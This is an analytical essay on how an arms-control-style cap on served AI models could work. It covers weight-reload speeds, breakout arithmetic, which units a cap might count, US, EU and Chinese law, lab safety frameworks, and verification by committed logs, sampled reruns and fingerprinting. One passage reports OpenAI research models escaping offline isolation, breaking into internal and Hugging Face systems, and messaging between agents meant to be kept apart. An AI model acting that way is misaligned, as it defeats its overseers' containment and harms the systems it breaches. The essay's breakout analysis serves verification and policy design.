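The best measurements for a trillion-parameter model come from *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) by LMSYS, which works on open-source serving software. LMSYS compared several ways of loading new weights for Kimi K2 into engines that were already running. Reading the weights from disk took several minutes. Broadcasting them over the network from the training servers took 53 seconds, because a few machines did most of the sending. When every training server sent its own share directly to the chips that needed it, the transfer took 7.2 seconds. A less flexible system from the AI search company Perplexity took about 1.2 seconds. Moonshot's own tool updates Kimi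 K2 across thousands of accelerators in about 20 seconds, according to PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine*, a page in a public software index.

These transfers replaced one set of weights with another, so they did not add copies. The times do not include starting the engines. The transfers matter more for an agreement that restricts particular models, because an operator could swap a permitted model for a forbidden one of the same design in seconds, without stopping the program.

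Engineers want models to load this fast for ordinary commercial reasons. Many cloud companies load a customer's model only when someone sends it a request and remove it when the requests stop, which lets rarely used models share chips. The customer has to wait while the model loads. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists one system that starts models up to 49 times faster than loading them from remote storage, and another that cuts the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7.

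New START's parties could declare rapid reload unwarranted because neither planned to depend on it. A similar declaration about AI models would be much harder to get, because cloud companies reload their chips with models throughout the day.

### A data center with 100,000 accelerators

A cap on copies might cause only a short delay. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and takes up 1 terabyte. A server with eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has 1,536 gigabytes in all, enough to hold one copy and handle requests. If the server reads the weights at 50 gigabytes per second, loading takes 20 seconds.

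A data center with 100,000 of these accelerators has 12,500 servers and can hold 12,500 copies. If an agreement capped it at 1,550 copies, the same number as New START's limit on warheads, those copies would take up 12,400 accelerators. The remaining 87,600 would have room for 10,950 more, so the operator could reach eight times the limit without buying or moving any hardware.

The memory figure is close to that of real machines. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, lists 1,440 gigabytes for its DGX B200 server, or 180 per chip, which leaves 440 gigabytes for requests once the model is loaded. The newer DGX B300 has 2.1 terabytes, enough for two copies with little room left over. Models have grown too. LMSYS (2026) served Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes, which would nearly fill a DGX B200.

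The 20 seconds are less certain, because the speed depends on where the operator keeps the file. NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* gives guidelines for reading from shared storage when many servers read together, and its *Storage Architecture* gives them for one server reading alone. For an older generation of servers, NVIDIA also gives the speeds of a machine's own drives and ordinary memory. At those speeds, 1 terabyte would take the following times to read.

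| Where the weights are | Gigabytes per second | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage, all servers reading | 1.25 to 3.91 | 4 to 13 minutes |
| Shared storage, one server reading | 4 to 40 | 25 seconds to 4 minutes |
| The server's own drives | 50 | 20 seconds |
| The server's ordinary memory | 200 | 5 seconds |

So the example works only if every server already has the file on its own drives. That is easy to arrange, because even the older servers had 30 terabytes of drive space each. An operator planning to break the cap could copy the file to all 12,500 servers months ahead, and an agreement that didn't limit stored models would allow it. Starting the engines might add a minute or two. If the servers had to load the file from shared storage instead, the whole operation might take 15 minutes.

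The operator could also use the permitted copies to make the others, which is impossible with warheads. *λScale* (2025) sends weights over a fast network from one server's accelerators to another's. If each of the 1,550 servers in use sent its weights to an empty one, there would be 3,100 copies. Two more rounds would bring the number to 12,400, almost the whole site. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 80 gigabytes per second for one server's network connection. At that speed, each round would take 12.5 seconds and all three would take less than 40. Thousands of servers sending at once would probably be slower, but the number of copies would still double each round.

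The operator could therefore exceed the cap within minutes, compared with weeks for bombers and months for submarine missiles. But breakout time is the time needed to reach an excess that matters, and loading the copies may not be enough to reach one. An extra copy of a model is useful only while it runs, whereas a warhead adds to a country's striking power as soon as technicians fit it to a missile.

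In the example, the 10,950 extra copies would do about as much work in one hour as the permitted copies do in seven. If the other party noticed after an hour and could get them shut down, the operator would have gained seven hours of work. If nobody noticed for a month, the operator would have gained seven months. How long a breakout takes depends on its purpose. An operator trying to get ahead in scientific research might need weeks, while a cyberattack might take only an afternoon.

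### When a model counts as served

New START counted a missile in a deployed launcher even if its crew could not have fired it that day. The closest rule for AI would count any copy of a model in accelerator memory, whether or not it was answering requests.

The system in *Tangram* shows why the parties might want such a rule. It leaves the weights of inactive models in accelerator memory, so the next request for one doesn't have to wait for it to load. If only models answering requests counted, an operator could fill every spare chip with idle copies and stay within the cap.

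But an operator could get around the stricter rule by keeping the weights in ordinary memory. The older NVIDIA servers had 2 terabytes of it, enough for the model in the example, and could load the weights onto the accelerators in five seconds. If the rule covered ordinary memory too, the operator could keep the weights on the drives and load them in 20 seconds. And a rule that covered the drives would limit stored models, which the parties had meant to leave unrestricted.

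The parties would also have to choose between counting at one moment and counting over a period. A cloud company with 1,000 customers' models might have 50 loaded at noon and a different 50 an hour later. The company would change its list of loaded models thousands of times in the five days that New START allowed for reporting a missile's move.

### Four possible units

A cap could limit the number of distinct models, copies, outputs per second, or accelerators allotted to serving. To compare these options, suppose an operator runs 100 copies of one model on 800 accelerators (again, illustrative numbers) and then makes a single change.

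| Change | Distinct models | Copies | Outputs per second | Accelerators serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | Baseline | 800 |
| Replaces the copies with 50 fine-tuned variants, two copies of each | 50 | 100 | About the same | 800 |
| Compresses the model to half its size and fills the freed memory | 1 or 2 | 200 | Probably higher | 800 |
| Handles more requests in each batch | 1 | 100 | Several times higher | 800 |
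| Switches half the chips to training | 1 | 50 | Half | 400 |

The number of distinct models is a poor guide to how much AI an operator is using, since even a small firm that hosts its customers' models might serve thousands. Many of those would be fine-tuned variants, made by training an existing model a little further. In a common method called LoRA, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Many variants can then share one copy of the original.

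A small addition to a model can make a large difference, which is a reason not to count all its variants as one. LMSYS used LoRA to train Kimi K3 for 12 hours and raised its score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. An agreement would also have to specify whether a compressed version counts as a new model, and it might need a rule for helper models. LMSYS trained a small "draft" model that predicts what Kimi K3 will write next, so that Kimi K3 only has to check the predictions, and an inspector could reasonably count the pair as one model or two.

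Counting distinct models makes sense if the concern is particular models. For instance, two countries might agree not to serve a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens, and serving even one copy would then be a violation. They would still have to decide how much retraining turns a prohibited model into a different one.

Copies look more like warheads, but how much work a copy does depends heavily on how the operator arranges the chips. Epoch AI's rack has 13.4 terabytes of accelerator memory and spreads one 500-gigabyte copy over all 72 chips. The same rack could instead hold 24 copies on three chips each, but it would probably produce less text, because each group of three chips would have to read the full weights for a much smaller batch of users. So an operator could comply with a strict cap on copies by using more chips for each copy, and might do more work than before.

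Some services also split the work on a request between copies of the model. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 128 accelerators in which some chips process users' requests and others generate the answers. Each group needs the weights, but neither provides the whole service alone.

Capacity can grow without new complete copies of a model. *Unlock the Potential of Fine-grained LLM Serving via Dynamic Module Scaling* (2025) presents a system that duplicates individual layers of a model wherever chips have spare memory. A count of complete copies would miss these extra layers. It would also count a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model the same as a copy of Kimi K3, which would encourage operators to fill their allowance with their largest models, much as New START's bomber rule favored bombers with large loads.

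Outputs per second come closer to measuring work done, and this is the only one of the four units that rises when batching improves. But the number also depends on what users ask for. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the world's newest NVIDIA chips running a model like Kimi K2.6 could have produced 20 billion tokens per second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million, a fortieth as many, if each came with 128,000. Agents, models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, tend to need the longer inputs, so a cap based on ordinary chat might never restrict them.

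Tokens from different models also differ in value. A limit on actual output would do nothing to prevent breakout, because a data center that produced very little during an inspection could run at full speed a second later.

In the table, the number of accelerators stays the same through the first three changes and falls only when the operator takes chips away from serving. It is hard to decide which chips are "serving", because much modern training also involves serving. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many practice problems, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's notes on how Moonshot built the model, describes machines that switch between answering and training. LMSYS trained Kimi K3 on shared chips as well.

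A model working on practice problems during training is a served model, because its developer's software is sending it requests. If the chips running it count, a cap on serving also limits this kind of training. If they don't, an operator could give a model real programming or research tasks, score the results, and call the work practice.

### Accelerators as launchers

The parties could avoid that argument by counting every accelerator, whatever it was doing. New START's limit of 800 similarly covered launchers whether they were loaded or empty.

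Accelerators are AI's closest equivalent to a launcher, because an owner can't copy one the way it can copy a file. A party with 16,000 accelerators could load no more than 2,000 copies of the model in the example, even if it had the file on every disk it owned. To load more, it would have to buy more accelerators and find the buildings and electricity for them.

New START's ceilings of 800 in total and 700 deployed allowed one launcher or bomber in reserve for every seven in use. Applying the same ratio to the 12,400 accelerators that hold 1,550 copies would allow about 14,200 accelerators in total, so the illustrative data center would have to give up 86 percent of its chips.

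No operator would easily accept such a limit, because accelerators have other uses. One that isn't serving a model can train a new one or run a scientific simulation. An empty silo has no use except to hold a missile, so the US Air Force lost little by keeping 50 of them. A limit on accelerators low enough to prevent breakout would restrict all of that other work too. Exempting training would leave the reserve intact, since the exempt chips could switch to serving within minutes.

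The comparison also fails because accelerators improve so quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI *Data Insights*, November 2026), Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as calculating speed.

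Raw computing capacity depends on both the number of chips and their speed, but even a cap on capacity would have missed part of the growth. Each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6).

An operator can also replace old chips with new ones and keep the same count. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's newest rack does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one when running agents. That is a best case from NVIDIA's own tests, measured per megawatt rather than per chip, but a much smaller gain would still undermine a cap on the number of chips. Better software has a similar effect. The draft model LMSYS trained helped raise Kimi K3's speed for a single user from about 113 tokens per second to 423.

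The parties could assign each type of accelerator points based on its performance, much as START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. They would have to add new types every year or so and argue about how many points each should get. START's numbers lasted longer because a missile's maximum load seldom changed.

Even a good count of chips would leave wide uncertainty about how much AI they could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could work at once on the accelerators that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. Their estimate was tens to hundreds of millions with today's most capable models and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. A party limited to a fixed number of chips could therefore run fewer strong agents or many more weaker ones.

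### Why the line may still be worth drawing

A stored model does nothing. Almost anyone can store a terabyte, but very few organizations have the resources to run 10,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The best argument for limiting only served models is that, if the danger comes from AI working on a huge scale, the limit applies to the step that requires scarce resources.

The hardware is expensive and in demand. By January 2026, companies had sold accelerators equivalent to more than 15 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Running them all would take over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Li and Bye note that a shortage of high-speed memory limits how many more can be made. In May, Epoch AI estimated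 that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while several rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold.

In a real data center, most of the 87,600 accelerators that the example treats as spare would already be training models or running customers' jobs. An operator that used them to exceed a cap would have to interrupt that work, and would lose more of it the longer the violation lasted.

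It would also need enough electricity. NVIDIA (2024) lists a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a DGX B200. At that rate, 1,550 servers need 22 megawatts and 12,500 need 179, before cooling. A site built with only 22 megawatts could not run the other servers even if they were installed. That suggests a limit on power might be a useful backup to a limit on chips, although it would also loosen as each new generation of servers did more computing per megawatt.

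These constraints mostly affect parties that don't yet have much hardware. A country with a few thousand accelerators can't break out on a large scale no matter how many models it stores, while a country with millions already has everything it needs to do so. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the two agreed to serve equal numbers of copies but didn't limit their other accelerators, the United States would keep by far the larger reserve. China would therefore have good reason to ask for a limit on accelerators as well, which the United States would have good reason to refuse.

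Keeping copies scarce also does not protect against harms that take only a few of them. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. A cap of 1,550 copies, or even ten, would not have prevented that. GLM 5.3 is also open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and serve it.

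## Laws and proposals that separate held, internally used and released models

Before two countries could count served models, they would have to agree on when a model starts to count. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already faced a similar choice in deciding when duties such as publishing a safety report begin. They usually chose the moment when a company makes a model available to outsiders, so the duties do not cover models that only its own staff use. None of the laws discussed here caps how many copies of a model a company can run.

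### Europe: on the market or in service

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the finished product built around the model, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company places a system or a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" is a separate event that applies only to systems, and it happens when a company supplies a system to its first user or starts using the system itself ("for own use in the Union for its intended purpose").

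A bank that writes an AI program to assess its own loan applicants has put a system into service under the EU AI Act, even if nobody else runs it. But a developer that trains a general-purpose model and lets only its researchers use it has not placed the model on the market. Article 1 of the Act, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, provides for rules on the use of AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only rules on placing them on the market.

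Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, narrows this gap. If a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company could argue that its research falls under this exemption. A regulator might answer that a model that writes the code for the company's chatbot is essential to providing it.

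The European trigger would also need changing before anyone could use it for a cap, because it is the first time a company makes a model available, and withdrawing the model later does not undo that. Under New START, a missile stopped counting as deployed when a crew removed it from its silo. A cap on served models also needs a status that can end, or an operator could never get back under the limit by shutting models down.

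### California and New York: separate duties for internal use

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore run 10,000 copies for its own engineers and let an outside laboratory test the model without having deployed it under the law.

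New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of "deploy" word for word.

New York had considered a broader definition of deployment. An earlier text published by the New York State Senate defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation. Under that wording, a company would have deployed a model as soon as its engineers began using it for ordinary work. Lawmakers dropped this definition and dealt with internal use separately, as California had.

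Both states place most of their duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties depend on what the developer is doing with the model.

| Stage | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or storing a model | Publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights | The same, and file a disclosure statement with the state |
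| Using it internally | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
| Deploying it | Publish a report on the model, with summaries of risk assessments | The same |
| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

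Both states' laws therefore cover internal use, but the public learns much less about it. The summaries go to a state office and are exempt from public records laws. The published framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company has some freedom to decide when its staff's use requires a review.

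New York's disclosure statement comes closest to a register of who is running advanced models. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without one. Since "deploy" already covers access for outsiders, "operate" presumably includes running a model in-house. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it does not have to list the company's models, the copies it runs or its accelerators. The state could therefore know that a company runs a frontier model without knowing whether it runs one copy or 10,000.

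The laws' threshold may also exclude many of the models they seem to be about. Both states define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that. Some of these advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted operations as the laws do, the models below the threshold fall outside the definition no matter how many people use them.

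California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies to a given company or model. The number of operations used in training is hard for outsiders to verify because they usually have to estimate it. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high.

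### China: where the weights are

China's draft export controls of October 2026 distinguish AI models by where they are deployed. The controls cover 23 AI technologies and would apply to a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not to one that gives foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Shanghai company could therefore serve a million customers in Brazil from Chinese data centers without a license, but might need one to install the same model on a server in São Paulo for a single customer.

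This makes sense for a government that wants to keep control of its technology, since the Brazilian customers never receive the weights. It would be a poor basis for limiting how much AI is in use, because it would leave out all of a company's work inside China, whether for its staff or for the public.

### OpenAI: what a model can reach

OpenAI has written more detailed rules for its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

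A model in the research stage already answers requests, so it is a served model, but OpenAI keeps it in an isolated environment without internet access. When employees start using it for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and from then on relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and on having trained the model to behave as intended.

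OpenAI splits internal use into two stages, according to what the model can affect. The state laws treat both stages as internal use. The difference between the stages matters for a cap because a copy working on a practice problem in isolation can do less immediate damage than one that can edit the company's code.

But isolated use can still be large. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's research setups can be larger than those it offers the public. The company gave the example of a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations for fluid flow.

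Some of OpenAI's rules apply before anyone outside the research team uses a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes the first model to reach the "Critical" level, which it did for cybersecurity.

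An accident two months earlier had shown why a company might want such a rule. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them offline. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They also used an internal file service to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this. In August, OpenAI said it was tightening isolation, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

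It is doubtful that California's law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also lists a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was about hacking, so lawyers could argue either way. The company published its own account on 26 August.

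### Proposals to limit training, research or ability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in late 2025. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research while preserving access to current AI applications. A company could keep serving its existing models but could not train a much larger one, even if it never put that model into service. This is nearly the reverse of New START, which let both countries build new missiles as long as they stayed within the limits on deployed ones.

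That approach avoids having to count copies, and it makes sense if the main danger is a model that does not exist yet. It does little about models that are already dangerous. It also needs a boundary between permitted use and prohibited research, since a company can use a model it already has to look for better training methods.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation that include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models faster and faster. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

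The length of the wait would matter more as AI research speeds up. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model with help from the previous one. A 90-day wait would cut its output from about three generations a year to fewer than two. If AI help shortened the work to ten days, the company could produce 36 generations a year without the wait, but fewer than four with it. Even if the work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26.

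These figures assume that every generation counts as "much stronger" than the last. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so a law would have to measure each new model against the last one that had completed a wait. The company could also keep using the older model for research during the wait.

An advantage of Amodei's rule is that it need not restrict safety testing. But enforcing it requires knowing what a model is doing inside the company, which is harder than finding out whether it is loaded. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug may be working on a customer's product or on the software that will train the model's successor. And if the rule applied only to the developer, a company that released a model on the first day of the wait could not use it for AI research, while its competitors could.

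In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Because the limits concern capability, they would presumably apply to unreleased models too.

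OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If a model assigned three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, that is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

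Kaplan objected in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at programming, for instance, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. The objection is sound even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

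The proposal also leaves out most of what a treaty would need. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Limiting release or limiting all use

A cap that covered only released models would have advantages. Outsiders can see a release, because a company has to tell customers about a product before they can use it. Release also exposes a model to people who want to misuse it. OpenAI's rules reflect this risk, with more tests before release than before staff use, and outside testing for its most capable models. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. A government worried mainly about criminals using AI could therefore reduce that risk a lot by controlling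 release.

A cap on release would also leave developers free to test their models. OpenAI has to run a model to find out whether it tries to get around security restrictions. It also has teams of its strongest models attack its isolated research environments to look for weaknesses. A strict limit on all use would hinder this testing, and could prevent a company from measuring a model's perplexity, which requires running the model on text.

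But a cap on release would not prevent some of the uses that worry AI companies most. The model that broke into Hugging Face was never released. Recursive self-improvement doesn't require release either. A company that keeps its best model to itself already gets a research advantage that competitors can't buy, and the cap would give it another reason not to release the model. If two countries agreed not to release models above a certain ability, each could still have its companies build such models and use them secretly for military or scientific work.

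Rivals would be right to worry more about models used only internally than about public products. Both sides have at least partial access to a released model and can study what it does, but neither can study the other's internal models. A cap on release alone would therefore miss too much in an agreement between states, though it is a reasonable starting point for consumer protection.

A cap on all use would close this gap, but it would also cover some activities that nobody wants to limit, such as testing new models. A company near its cap would have to choose between using its next copy to serve customers and using it to test a new model. It might test less because customers pay. The cap would also limit reinforcement learning, which relies on served models. Someone who wants to slow AI development might welcome that, but the parties should decide it openly rather than cause it accidentally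 through the definition.

### Test silos and test copies

New START's negotiators had a similar problem, because both countries needed to test missiles. They left missiles in test silos out of both limits on deployed weapons, but counted the silos toward the limit of 800. They did not count training silos toward any of the limits.

An AI agreement could copy the rule for test silos by exempting model copies used for testing from a cap on served models, but counting the accelerators that run them toward an overall ceiling. A developer could then test without using up its allowance of served copies, but could not use the exemption to justify unlimited extra chips. AI has no good equivalent of a training silo, since an accelerator that can test a model can also run it in service.

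The treaty's exemption for test silos was safe partly because it was small. The United States had only four test silos, so using them for war would have added only four missiles. Test silos were also at known sites, and classifying a silo as a test silo did not make it more useful.

Companies run a lot of AI for research and testing, and they can describe ordinary work as testing. California's exemption depends on whether outside access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. That rule may be good enough for California, which can sue a company and question its employees, but a foreign government would be much less likely to find out the true purpose.

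The parties could instead reserve a fixed group of isolated servers for tests, much as New START named the sites where a country could keep test launchers. Suppose they allow 1,550 served copies and another 50 for testing. If a set of safety tests takes 1,000 copies one day, it would take 50 copies 20 days, and a developer facing that delay would probably ask for a larger allowance.

Even 50 copies could do a lot of other work. If each copy could run 200 agents at once, 50 would be enough for all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's mathematics project, although long tasks would take more memory and might require more copies. Agents isolated from the internet could still work on a weapon design or a better training method, and an employee could carry the result out of the building. To rule that out, inspectors would need to check what the exempt copies were doing as well as count them.

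## Checking which model a declared data center is running

An inspector at a data center would have much the same job as one counting the reentry vehicles on a missile. The operator declares which model it is serving, and the inspector wants evidence that this model produced the data center's answers. The operator will not hand over the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model.

Inspecting the chips at a single moment would prove little, because an operator can swap models in seconds. Researchers have instead worked on ways to check a model's answers after it has produced them. An inspector can rerun a sample of the work on a trusted computer, ask for a mathematical proof that the declared model did the work, or rely on signed statements from the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the safety organization FAR.AI on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, judged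 that current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running.

### Fixing the records in advance

Reruns and proofs both start with a commitment, a short number that ties the operator to a file without revealing it. In the simplest version, the operator runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of, say, 32 bytes, called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The operator gives the inspector the hash when the agreement begins. If the operator later presents different weights, their hash won't match.

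The operator also logs every request, along with the answer, the time, the accelerators used, and the random seed (the starting number for the software's random choices). It can cover the whole log with one hash by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, which takes about 30 rounds for a billion entries. To show later that an entry was in the log, the operator reveals the entry and about 30 of these hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

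If the operator sends the inspector this final number every hour, the operator can no longer change an entry without being caught, so the inspector can decide on Friday which of Monday's answers to check. New START needed a freeze on activity at the base because nothing on a missile shows what it carried last week. A committed log makes a freeze largely unnecessary for declared work and covers the whole period between visits.

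### Rerunning a sample

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an inspection system that is built on such records and could enforce a list of approved models. After the operator has committed to its log, the inspector draws random numbers to select the entries to check. The operator then loads its weights onto a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have examined and physically secured. The cluster checks that the weights match the commitment, runs the model on the selected requests, and compares the results with the log. Both sides learn whether they match, and the cluster wipes its memory.

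The institute would repeat the calculation on several kinds of trusted cluster, so that a single compromised one could not decide the result. Building these clusters is a large part of the difficulty, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) listed it among the work still to be done.

Checking an answer by running it back through the model takes less computing than writing it. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but a cluster that already has the full answer can process all of its tokens together. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with computers run by untrusted outside contributors, says the checks were up to 100 times faster than the original work. The project rewarded contributors for valid batches of answers and penalized them for invalid ones. It could check a random sample instead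 of every batch because contributors did not know which batches it would pick.

Reruns rarely match exactly, even when everyone is honest. Accelerators round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip kept only two significant digits, adding 100, 4 and 4 from left to right would give 100, but adding the two 4s first would give 110. Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of additions per token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different answers, although the software always chose the model's top-scoring token.

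Their own method measures how far an answer departs from the rerun. The software commonly adds a random number to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the highest total. If the inspector knows the seed, the cluster can add the same random numbers. For example, if "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the model should have written "dog". The gap is zero if the log also has "dog", and 0.3 if it has "cat". A gap of 0.01 would probably come from rounding, but many large gaps would suggest a different model or different settings.

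Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each of nine setups per model. Some setups were honest but used different accelerators or software. Others had a deliberate change, such as weights compressed to four bits or a slightly higher temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random). They calibrated the test on half the data and evaluated it on the other half, using settings that wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of honest batches.

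In honest runs with the same seed, over 98 percent of tokens matched. The method distinguished runs with four-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, roughly the length of a short answer. Subtler changes to the two smaller models took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, the basic test could not reliably detect the temperature change with a mix of accelerators, but it could when the inspector's hardware and software matched the operator's.

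That model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Rounding and the other requests in a batch can affect which weights it uses. Kimi K2 and many other large models are also mixtures of experts, so a treaty might have to require the trusted cluster to use the same hardware as the data center.

### Fingerprints and tests from outside

An inspector can learn more from each token if the operator also saves some of the model's internal numbers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs small numbers more. A rerun then recalculates them, and the test counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. The check fails if there are more than 38 mismatches.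 The test also sets limits on smaller differences.

Honest runs on different accelerators and software never had more than 28 mismatches, while hidden instructions added to the request, including a short one to praise tacos, caused at least 67. A different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and no misses in the settings they tested. Saving the fingerprints took about a quarter of a millisecond per token. A similar fingerprint from Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit weights from two tokens.

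These results are encouraging for detecting the simplest violation, serving one model in place of another. But Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning, which can matter a great deal, is much harder to detect. Fingerprints also show that someone ran the declared model over the text, but not that the model wrote it, so an inspector would want to check the choice of tokens too.

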